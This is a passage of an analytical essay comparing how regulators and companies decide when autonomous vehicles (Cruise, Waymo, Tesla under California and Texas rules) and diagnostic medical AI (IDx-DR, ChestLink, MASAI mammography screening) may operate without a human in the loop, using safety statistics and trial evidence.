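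New software is not on the list. Companies must tell the DMV which software version their cars run when they register them for testing, but an update does not by itself require them to drive more test miles. The DMV had also proposed that companies submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. It dropped the proposal after companies objected that "material" was unclear and the work burdensome. Requiring 50,000 new miles for every update would probably be unworkable, and it would delay safety fixes. But under the current rules, a car can qualify for a permit based on one version's test record and then carry passengers while running a different version.

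### What 50,000 miles can show

If a company completes its 50,000 miles without a given kind of failure, the true rate of that failure could still be as high as 3 in 50,000 miles, or one per 16,700 miles, by the rule of three. For a heavy vehicle, with 500,000 miles, the upper bound is one per 167,000 miles.

Human drivers do far better than that on crashes. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out what a self-driving fleet would need to match them in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without one:

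3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275,000,000

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover about 275 million miles. California's minimum for a light vehicle is about 50,000 miles, or one 5,500th of that distance. All the test miles in the state's latest annual report add up to about 9 million, roughly a thirtieth of the distance, and they came from many different systems.

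Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or about one per 526,000 miles. Showing that a vehicle matches that rate would take about 1.6 million miles without a reported crash. That is more than the million miles a heavy vehicle needs across both phases, and far more than the 100,000 a light vehicle needs.

Driving 50,000 miles without a reported crash is not enough to distinguish a car that drives as well as people from one that drives much worse. At the human crash rate, a car has about a 91% chance of completing that distance without a reported crash. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 39% chance, or 62% if the safety driver prevented half of its crashes.

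The 50,000-mile minimum is better at detecting frequent failures, so it can show that a car isn't ready even though it can't show that the car is as safe as a human driver. A car that needs rescuing once every 1,000 miles would need about 50 rescues in that distance, enough to estimate its rate at between roughly one per 760 miles and one per 1,350 miles. The DMV could use such a figure to refuse a permit or to check whether the car had improved since the company's last application. The minimum also makes a company test on the roads and junctions and in the weather where it wants to operate, and it stops a newcomer from going straight from a test track to running cars without a safety driver.

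Crashes and stoppages in the driverless phase reflect only the car and its remote staff, because no safety driver can take over. More miles with a safety driver would not provide this evidence, but the public bears the risk of gathering it. If the first 50,000 miles cannot rule out a tenfold increase in crashes, the decision to begin the second 50,000 has to rest on other evidence.

### The safety case

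That evidence is supposed to come from the safety case, a structured argument that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk. The 2026 rules require a company to submit a comprehensive description of its safety case with each main permit application, including applications to test with a safety driver. According to Inside Global Tech, the federal road safety regulator had for nearly a decade only encouraged companies to publish safety self-assessments, and the companies tended to submit high-level descriptions.

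A safety case can include evidence that a count of miles leaves out. For example, a company might claim that its car will stop safely if a sensor fails, and support this with tests in which engineers disabled each sensor in turn. The DMV could learn more about that danger from a few hundred such tests than from millions of ordinary miles in which no sensor failed. Under the rules, companies must provide evidence on five subjects: component failures, hazards that arise even when everything works as designed, the risks particular to machine learning, cyberattacks, and day-to-day operations. They must also cover 14 topics, including how they test, how remote staff support the cars, and how they investigate incidents.

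The DMV asks only for a description of the evidence, because it considers the full evidence too technical and voluminous to require. It accepts that no single safety standard exists, so each company may choose its own methods and explain them. It can send the case to outside experts, though the industry group SVLG complained that nobody had published the criteria for choosing those experts.

SFMTA thought the December draft relied too much on such descriptions. The agency argued that every applicant will say its cars deal properly with emergency crews, yet police kept reporting cars that pulled around officers who were trying to close a road. Police escorting dignitaries have had to station one motorcycle officer in front of each self-driving car to keep it from moving. The rules also require companies to answer emergency workers within 30 seconds, and the agency wanted monthly figures on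 how often they did so, instead of a promise in the application.

A safety case is still a better basis than mileage for removing the driver, because a reviewer can challenge each step of the argument and ask what would prove it wrong. How much it adds in practice will depend on whether the DMV has the staff and expertise to do that, and on how often it asks for the evidence behind the description.

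### Who can put the driver back

A robotaxi company needs approval from two state agencies. The DMV decides whether a car may use the roads and whether it needs a person at the wheel. The California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates other hired passenger transport, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. The 2026 rules don't change the commission's requirements.

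On 10 August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars were obstructing emergency crews. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. A safety driver would very probably have left the car where it was.

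The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October, with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers, so the suspension in effect restored human supervision. The commission also suspended Cruise's passenger permit, but the company already could not run driverless cars without the DMV's permission.

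Cruise had looked ready by the usual measures. In the year to November 2022, it reported nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles with a safety driver, or one per 96,000 miles, while Waymo reported one per 17,000. Cruise's mileage in that year alone was 17 times the minimum California has since set. The software's mistake came in a rare situation that ordinary testing was unlikely to produce, and there was no sign of it in the disengagement rate or the mileage.

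The DMV also depended on Cruise to learn what had happened. The DMV said Cruise had first shown it footage that ended before the dragging, and that it heard about the rest from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise later agreed to pay $112,500 to settle the commission's own complaint that it had withheld information. Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

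#### Steps short of suspension

The new rules give the DMV additional formal options between a request and a suspension. It can limit a company's fleet, area, hours or weather conditions, and it can require a safety driver under certain conditions. If a company were in Cruise's position, for example, the DMV could require safety drivers only at night or only in the districts where the trouble occurred. SFMTA welcomed the proposal for such measures in June 2025.

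The DMV normally gives 15 days' notice before fully suspending or revoking a permit, but it must act at once if it finds an imminent hazard, meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before it could finish investigating. The company can demand a hearing. To get a restriction lifted, the company must submit data on how it has fixed the problem, and the DMV must be satisfied. A driverless testing permit is valid only while the company also holds a permit to test with safety drivers, so a company testing without them is always allowed to return to testing with them.

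All of this depends on an official deciding to act, whereas in Dodge's factory plan full inspection resumes automatically. The DMV will soon receive monthly counts of stuck cars from every company that tests without drivers, but its rules set no number at which a company must bring back the safety driver.

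## How Waymo and Tesla made the decision for themselves

In Austin, Texas, Waymo and Tesla both carry passengers in cars with nobody at the controls, and neither needed a state permit to start. Until 28 May 2026, Texas let a company run a driverless car if the car could obey traffic law, met federal standards, and had a recording device, registration and insurance. The deleted passages of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* show that the earlier law also barred cities and state agencies from adding their own rules. An insurer could have refused cover, but the law let companies insure themselves. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, can investigate defects and press for recalls, but it doesn't approve cars before they go on the road. Each company could therefore decide for itself whether to remove the safety driver.

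### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and described its approval process in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by Waymo staff, sets out twelve criteria for approving a release. A release is a specific version of the software on a specific vehicle, for a stated use and set of places. Waymo puts each new release through this review, whereas California doesn't require new test miles for a software update.

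Several of the criteria concern how the car drives. Engineers test the software in conflicts that other road users start, and compare its crashes with those of a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. They also use real and simulated crashes to predict the release's crash rate at each level of severity, and compare it with a human benchmark. Other criteria cover stops that block traffic, obedience to road rules, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and rare situations that could badly injure someone. The rest mostly require that staff have done the necessary work, such as analysing hazards and reviewing every risk they still rate above "very low".

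Each criterion has an owner, who recommends a target. The company's Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation begins. Each owner then writes a report on how the release performed, and a steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then approves or rejects the release. It can also approve a release with limits, for example by capping the fleet's total mileage, dividing the miles among cities or introducing the software a few cars at a time.

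So Waymo has an evidence standard, a sign-off authority and a defined scope in place before the decision. But outsiders can't check how strict the standard is or whether a release meets it, because Favarò and colleagues publish none of the targets. They argue that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. By contrast, anyone could compare Covidence's model with its published 98% floor.

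The Safety Board also has a lot of discretion, because it weighs the twelve results together without a formula and no criterion outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues say that one failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past. This discretion is defensible, since a formula could let a good average hide a serious flaw, but a board under commercial pressure could also use it to explain away a missed target. A separate team writes Waymo's safety case and another reviewer checks it for bias, but they all work for Waymo.

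After a launch, a field safety team watches for new risks, and the company can suspend part or all of the service. The paper gives no numerical threshold for a suspension.

### Waymo's crashes against the human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes. The 95% confidence intervals treat the human rate as exact and use the Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates.

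| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million miles without a death that RAND calculated a fleet would need. But these figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether Waymo met that threshold.

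These reductions are too large to be due to chance, but they could be due to an unfair benchmark. Waymo raises its estimate of human drivers' injury crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates drivers never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

Location has a larger effect on the calculated reduction in crashes. Waymo's cars have similar injury-crash rates in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. But the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix, partly because Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The reduction is therefore larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%), even though the cars' injury-crash rate is slightly higher in San Francisco. Against the Phoenix benchmark, the San Francisco cars would still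 have 66% fewer injury crashes.

Waymo can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day, and its five cities have little snow. The benchmark also includes every kind of driver, so it doesn't show whether the cars are safer than a sober, careful person. Human drivers often have older cars, which could also skew the comparison, but a study of insurance claims partly addresses this. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars.

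The advantage also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, almost half of all its injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 169. Waymo doesn't say in this comparison how often its car was the one in front.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurers' research body, made its own comparison. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and reports 68% fewer crashes than human drivers had. The researchers had to judge which Waymo crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police, and they counted 64. If they had wrongly left out another 64, Waymo would still have had about a third fewer crashes than human drivers. The reduction was only 35%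 in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, based on a small sample. Waymo's own figures, which run to 2026 and count only injury crashes, show an 84% reduction in Austin.

All of this is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on the same city streets. But it couldn't have justified removing the driver in 2020, because Waymo gathered it by running cars without drivers. Waymo says it decides whether a release is safe enough before deploying it, then uses the crash record to check that approval process. The record also combines data from many releases, so it is weak evidence of how safe the newest one is.

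The IIHS study also can't show whether the same Waymo cars would have crashed less with the safety driver still there, because IIHS didn't calculate a crash rate for supervised driving. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS judged serious enough for a police report, 25 happened while a person was supervising the car.

### Tesla's steps in Austin

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. It carried invited guests in ordinary Model Y cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In December it tested cars with nobody aboard. On 22 January 2026 it began offering public rides in a few cars without an employee inside, while staff followed in other vehicles.

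In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors. Outsiders had inferred this from rides logged on a website called Robotaxi Tracker. *特斯拉奥斯汀Robotaxi全面取消车内安全员* (DoNews, 2026), a machine-written news item, reports 170 rides in 54 cars over two weeks, all without a monitor. If those rides were a random sample, up to 1.8% of all rides could still have had a monitor. The item also reports that corrections to the site's data explain part of the apparent jump in unmonitored cars.

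On 3 September, Tesla announced that its fleet had driven more than a million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). The same day, it put dozens of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or brake pedal, on Austin's streets (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026, *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin*). A conventional safety driver can't take over a Cybercab, so bringing back human control would mean using different cars or refitting these. On 2 November, Fort Worth became the seventh city with unmonitored rides (IT之家, 2026, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*).

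#### What Tesla had published

When the service opened, Tesla's regular safety reports covered customers' cars with a driver at the wheel, so they offered little evidence about how the cars performed without one. This was still true in December and January, when Tesla first removed the monitors. In July 2026, IIHS reported that Waymo was still the only company to provide its driverless mileage.

Federal rules require Tesla to report crashes, but its early reports from Austin left out descriptions of what happened, which Tesla treated as confidential business information. Even with complete descriptions, calculating a crash rate would require the miles driven by the same cars over the same period. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids needing mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all the companies that report, but that method can't show how often any company's cars crash. Its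 data also end in 2024, before Tesla's service began.

Tesla's mileage announcements supply some of the missing information. Suppose that its cars had driven all of those miles in Austin without injuring anyone. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. A fleet only as safe as those drivers would have a 29% chance of driving 380,000 miles without an injury crash, and about a 4% chance of driving a million. A perfect record over a million miles in September would therefore have been fairly good evidence that Tesla's cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but a perfect record over 380,000 miles in July would not have been.

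Comparing serious injury rates takes far more miles. The human rate in Austin is 0.17 serious injuries per million miles, so a fleet no safer than people would have an 84% chance of driving a million miles without one. Tesla would need about 18 million miles without a serious injury to show that it was no worse. Its million miles are little evidence of safety without a count of the injuries that occurred over them.

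### The case for expanding gradually

Tesla said in January that it would begin with a few unmonitored cars in a fleet that still had monitors, and increase their share over time. The argument for this is reasonable. A company can collect driverless miles only by running driverless cars, and a small fleet limits the harm if the company has misjudged their safety. If Tesla's cars had injury crashes at twice the human rate in Austin, they would average 0.065 such crashes in the first 10,000 miles and 6.5 in a million. Waymo caps its fleet's mileage for the same reason.

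Starting small limits harm only if the company checks the results before it expands and is prepared to stop. Dodge's factory plan had fixed rules for both, but Tesla has published none. Tesla's unsupervised mileage more than doubled between late July and early September, and outsiders can't tell whether the company expanded because its safety results were good or because it had more cars ready.

People can object to the missing data without believing that Tesla's cars are dangerous. IIHS concluded that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, but it also warned that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Companies have to report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and could stop if its results got worse.

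### Whether the person left or moved

Both companies still employ people to look after the cars, so it matters what those people can do from where they now are.

Suppose a robotaxi starts to turn across a cyclist's path. A safety driver in the driver's seat can brake or steer. A monitor in the passenger seat can tell the car to stop but has no pedals. Staff in a following car mostly see the back of the robotaxi and may not see the cyclist, so even with a remote stop button they would have less information than someone inside. They are more useful after something has gone wrong, when they can reach the passengers, direct traffic or move the car. A remote worker may be dealing with another car and learn about the cyclist only after the crash.

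Remote staff are better at helping a car that has already stopped. When a Waymo car requests help, for example with getting round a blocked road, staff can advise it while the software continues to drive. Tesla has advertised jobs operating its vehicles remotely. Remote driving depends on a good connection and a clear view through the cameras, so it is better suited to moving a stranded car slowly than to avoiding a sudden collision.

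Waymo and Tesla have removed the person who could prevent a sudden crash, and have given the work of helping cars that cannot proceed on their own to remote staff or a roadside team. Favarò and colleagues include remote and roadside assistance in the system that Waymo reviews. Waymo's crash record therefore covers cars with that support, and a company that halved its remote staff would change the system even if it kept the same software.

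A safety driver looks after one car, but remote workers share a fleet, and many cars can need help at once. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) cites news reports of Waymo cars causing chaos in San Francisco during a mass power cut in December 2025. It also cites a report that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance crew responding to a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. Waymo's release criteria include targets for improper stops and stranded cars, but its public comparison with human drivers covers only crashes, so a blocked ambulance may never appear in it, even if someone dies because of the delay.

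### What Texas requires now

Since 28 May 2026, a company has needed authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. It must state that its cars can obey traffic law, comply with federal law, and come to a safe stop if the driving system fails. It must also confirm that they have a recording device, registration and insurance, and certify that it has given the state's public safety department a plan for emergency workers. The plan must explain how to reach a support specialist who is available whenever the car is operating, but the law doesn't specify how many cars one specialist may handle.

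Under the law, the department "shall approve" a complete application, which does not have to include test miles, crash rates or a safety case. An official who doubts that the cars are safe therefore can't refuse a complete application on that ground. Teslamagz (2026), a Tesla fan site, reported that Tesla received its approval as the requirement took effect. According to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the authorisation is free and never expires.

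The department's main power is to intervene afterwards, by suspending a company's authorisation or restricting how its cars operate, which could presumably include requiring a human driver. It began accepting public complaints about dangerous driverless cars when the requirement took effect. But before it can intervene, it must find that a car is not in safe operational condition and that its operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. The department says it is unlikely to act on anything less.

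Even then, the department can't stop the cars at once. It must send the company its evidence and allow a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the company fixes the problem and certifies the fix with an explanation, it keeps its authorisation. Otherwise, the department issues a decision, and the company can ask for a review, which may leave the cars on the road for another 20 days. Police can still enforce traffic law in the meantime. The department can suspend an authorisation immediately only when a company fails to keep its documents up to date.

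A suspended company can then ask for a hearing before a separate state office. If that office doesn't hold the hearing within 60 days of the department's final decision, the company automatically gets its authorisation back, even if it hasn't fixed the cars.

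## Medical images read without a doctor

A company that makes diagnostic software needs outside approval before the software can replace a doctor, whereas until May 2026 a robotaxi company in Texas could remove the driver on its own judgement. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise the software. In Europe, the maker needs a CE mark, which for all but the lowest-risk devices requires a certificate from an independent body. Each approval covers a stated use, so a program approved to assist a radiologist may not be legal to use in place of one.

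The evidence usually includes the test's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the percentage of people with a disease whom the test flags, so a test with low sensitivity misses many cases. Specificity is the percentage of people without the disease whom the test clears, and when it is low, many people are referred needlessly.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. IDx-DR, made by the Iowa company IDx, checks for this damage in photographs taken by a primary care clinic's staff. It gives a result within seconds, and no eye specialist looks at the pictures unless the device detects more than mild disease. The FDA authorised it in April 2018 for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and have not already been diagnosed with retinal damage. It was the first diagnostic AI that the agency allowed to work without a clinician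 interpreting the result.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 patients at ten clinics. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the images for the device after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took a second set of images of each patient, covering more than twice as much of the retina, and added a depth scan. Experienced readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these better images without seeing the device's results. This was a harder test than an earlier laboratory study, in which an almost identical version of the software reached 97% sensitivity but the experts graded the same photographs as the software.

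IDx discussed the pass marks with the FDA before the trial. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, and the targets were 85% and 82.5%. An outside firm locked the software and kept the results from IDx until the end, and nobody analysed the data early. IDx therefore couldn't adjust the software during the trial or stop the trial when the results looked good.

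Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the device caught 173 of them. Its estimated sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. Abràmoff and colleagues report that both figures exceeded their targets, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, 81.8% to 91.2%, includes values below the target. The trial therefore ruled out a sensitivity of 75% but not one of 84%. The device flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose sight was in danger, so most of the patients it missed had milder disease.

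The device could not get good enough images from another 33 patients, ten of whom had the disease. A clinic therefore has to send such patients to a specialist and can't treat a missing result as a negative one.

Whether 87% is good enough depends on what would happen to the patients otherwise. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. Of the 500 patients the trial recruited without seeking out people at high risk, 97 had more than mild disease, or about 194 in 1,000. If half of 1,000 such patients see a specialist who never makes a mistake, the specialist finds about 97 cases. If all 1,000 take the test during an ordinary clinic visit, the device finds about 169 cases and also sends to a specialist about 75 people whose disease is mild or absent.

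Real specialists do worse than that. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught between 33% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading scale. The calculation assumes that people who skip examinations are as likely to be ill as those who attend, and that the device gets a usable image of everyone. A patient who already sees a good specialist every year might be worse off switching to the device, partly because it looks for only one disease. In the trial, it did not flag six of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

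#### Liability and use since 2018

The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the device's maker accepts liability by contract in place of the clinician, and calls this arrangement exceptional. It makes sense when nobody at the clinic can read a retinal photograph, because nobody there could have caught the error. It also avoids the problem Green described in Detroit, where the people who chose a faulty system blamed the people who used it. But a patient can make a claim only after learning that the device missed something.

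The device is now called LumineticsCore, and its maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* summarises a randomised trial, ACCESS, in which the share of young people with diabetes who completed eye screening rose to 100% with an autonomous AI test. These figures describe access to testing and provide little information about how often the device misses disease in everyday use. Measuring the miss rate would require giving full examinations to a random sample of the patients it clears.

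The maker gathered new evidence when it changed the equipment. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a 2023 study at eight clinics that tested a version for a cheaper handheld camera, which captures less of the retina. The company publicly registered the study's targets and analysis in the first month of enrolment. Competitors have also copied the original study design. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested a rival device against a reading centre in three studies with more than 1,200 patients.

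### Reporting only the normal X-rays

A radiologist normally reads every chest X-ray and writes a report. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the report itself when it classifies an image as normal with high confidence, and leaves every other image to the radiologist. In 2022, ChestLink became the first product with a European certificate for reporting X-rays this way.

The restriction reduces what the maker has to prove. Software that reported every X-ray would have to recognise dozens of conditions and describe them correctly. ChestLink can do serious harm mainly by reporting an abnormal image as normal. If it fails to recognise a normal image, a radiologist reads it as before and the clinic merely saves less time.

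The maker can therefore set a very high bar for "normal" and accept that many healthy patients' images will still go to a radiologist. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, report that AI tools set up for this purpose have reached sensitivities above 99%, with specificities between 28% and 67%. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays, of which 400 are abnormal. At 99% sensitivity, the software wrongly clears four of the abnormal images. It correctly clears 168 of the 600 normal images at 28% specificity and 402 at 67%, so the higher specificity saves the hospital more than twice as much work without missing more abnormalities.

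By the rule of three, the software must read 300 abnormal images without a miss to show that it misses no more than about 1% of them. If only ten of those images show early lung cancer, the software could still be missing a quarter of such cancers.

Oxipit's other product, ChestEye, which drafts a full report on each image, gives an idea of what happens without the high bar. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*, which covered 1,470 patients, ChestEye reported no abnormality in 93 of the 263 images that showed one. That rate would be unacceptable for reports that nobody checks. The result doesn't count against ChestLink, but it does mean a hospital shouldn't judge one setting of a program by results from another.

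Before certification, ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 images in pilots where people supervised its reports, according to MedImaging. As with Tesla's million miles, the total means little without the number of errors. Each new hospital goes through three stages. In the first, Oxipit runs the software on the hospital's old images to see what share it could report. In the second, the company's medical staff and the hospital's radiologists check its live reports. In the third, the software reports alone. This order is sensible because it tests the software on the hospital's own machines and patients first, although radiologists who see the software's answer before giving their own may be too ready to agree with it.

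Actual use seems to be modest. Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania, which takes about 110,000 chest X-rays a year, adopted ChestLink for routine health checks of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad (AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*). Most of these people are healthy, so the software can clear many images with few chances to miss disease. Oxipit, the maker, estimated that it could report on 40% of the clinic's healthy patients, and its website now describes a clinic where the figure is "up to 80%". All these figures come from Oxipit, and none of them is an error rate. A Norwegian health trust began a pilot in June 2025.

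### One reader where there were two

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, despite a shortage of radiologists. The second reading finds about 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or one for roughly every 2,300 extra readings, according to a meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

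Lång's team in southern Sweden ran a randomised trial, MASAI, to test whether AI could take over most of the second readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest, about 92% of the total. The radiologists could see the score and, on riskier images, marks around suspicious areas. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

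In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram in the AI group and decided whether to call the woman back. The trial is therefore evidence only for removing the second reader from low-scoring mammograms.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
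| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings and had 29% more cancers found at screening. The trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, took longer to measure. Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening, and some are visible in hindsight on the earlier mammogram.

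#### The 20% margin

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Lång's team chose a margin of 20%, weighing the number of interval cancers against the reading that AI would save. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. Whether 44% less reading justifies that increase is a judgement about harm that statistics can't settle, and the people who set the margin make it on behalf of the women.

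Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the AI group's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its standard because the upper end is below 1.20, but it would have failed with a limit of 1.15. Allegretto went further than the data in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* by writing that AI support reduces interval cancers by 12%, since the trial is compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

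The trial also had a stopping rule that allowed the team to halt it if a check after about 80,000 women showed that the AI group's detection rate might have fallen as low as three cancers per 1,000. The rate was 6.1 per 1,000. Throughout the trial, the team also watched the share of women called back, because a drop could have meant that the single readers were missing cancers.

### Patient outcomes and agreement with doctors

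All of this is stronger evidence than a high concordance rate, which measures agreement with the doctor even when the doctor is wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's mammography software in the British health service, used 115,973 old mammograms and 39 months of follow-up, so it included cancers found after the screening. By that standard, the first human reader had a sensitivity of 43.7% and the AI 54.1%. If the researchers had used the first reader's decisions as the right answers, the reader would have scored 100%, and every cancer that only the AI found would have counted as a false positive.

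The IDx-DR trial avoided most of this problem by using better images and several expert graders. The trial measured how accurately the device detects disease, so it can't show that fewer patients went blind. Some research on chest X-rays relies on weaker standards. *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm*, a study of ChestEye in Catalonia, took one radiologist's report as the correct answer for each patient. Such a study can show that the software often agrees with a radiologist, but not that it is more accurate than one.

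MASAI compared two whole ways of working, so its results include any effect the scores had on the radiologists' behaviour. A screening programme needs this comparison when it considers removing the second reader.

Even the rate of interval cancers is only an indirect measure of deaths, and finding more cancers at screening isn't always a benefit. The AI group had 68 cancers that had not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began, compared with 45 in the control group. Some cancers of this kind would never have harmed the woman, so treating them harms her without any benefit. About half of the increase was in high-grade cancers, which are more likely to cause harm. A clear fall in interval cancers would be good evidence that the extra detection helps, but MASAI was not large enough to establish one.

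Evidence on outcomes also takes a long time to collect. Almost five years passed between the first woman's enrolment and the final result, and by then a newer Transpara was available. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version in the trial. The newer version is probably better, but it also changes which women get a second reader. Lång's team kept the trial's mammograms so that researchers can test later versions on women whose outcomes they already know. This is much quicker than a new trial, but it can't show how radiologists would react to the new scores.

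### Removing the last reader

In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced the first European certificate for software that reports some screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The software may report only mammograms that it classes as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist must read each of the others. The certificate covers organised screening and excludes women a doctor has referred because of symptoms. Eleven months earlier, Vara had obtained a certificate for its software to act as an independent second reader.

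Vara's best-known study, PRAIM, compared ordinary double reading with AI-supported double reading in more than 460,000 women in Germany. The AI-supported group had a higher detection rate, but radiologists took part in every case. Constantin (2026) points out in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the study did not test autonomous reading.

The MASAI trial gives a rough idea of what the last reader contributes, though it used different software. Among the first 80,000 women, 30,464 in the AI group had scores from 1 to 7, and the single reader found six cancers among them. That is one for every 5,000 or so readings, less than half the yield of a conventional second reader. Dropping those readings would have removed about two thirds of the remaining work and missed six of the 244 cancers found. The radiologists knew the scores were low and may have looked less carefully,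 so readers who didn't know the scores might have found more than six. Lång told Allegretto that the team is now running the same AI on the control group's mammograms, which would show how many cancers radiologists find in low-scoring images when they don't know the score.

#### A trigger for bringing radiologists back

Vara credits the certificate mainly to a monitoring system around the AI. The system tracks the mammography machines, daily performance, and the rates of cancer detection and recall at each site. If these move outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading everything. This automatic return to human review resembles the return to full inspection in Dodge's factory plan. None of the driving rules in California or Texas has a similar trigger.

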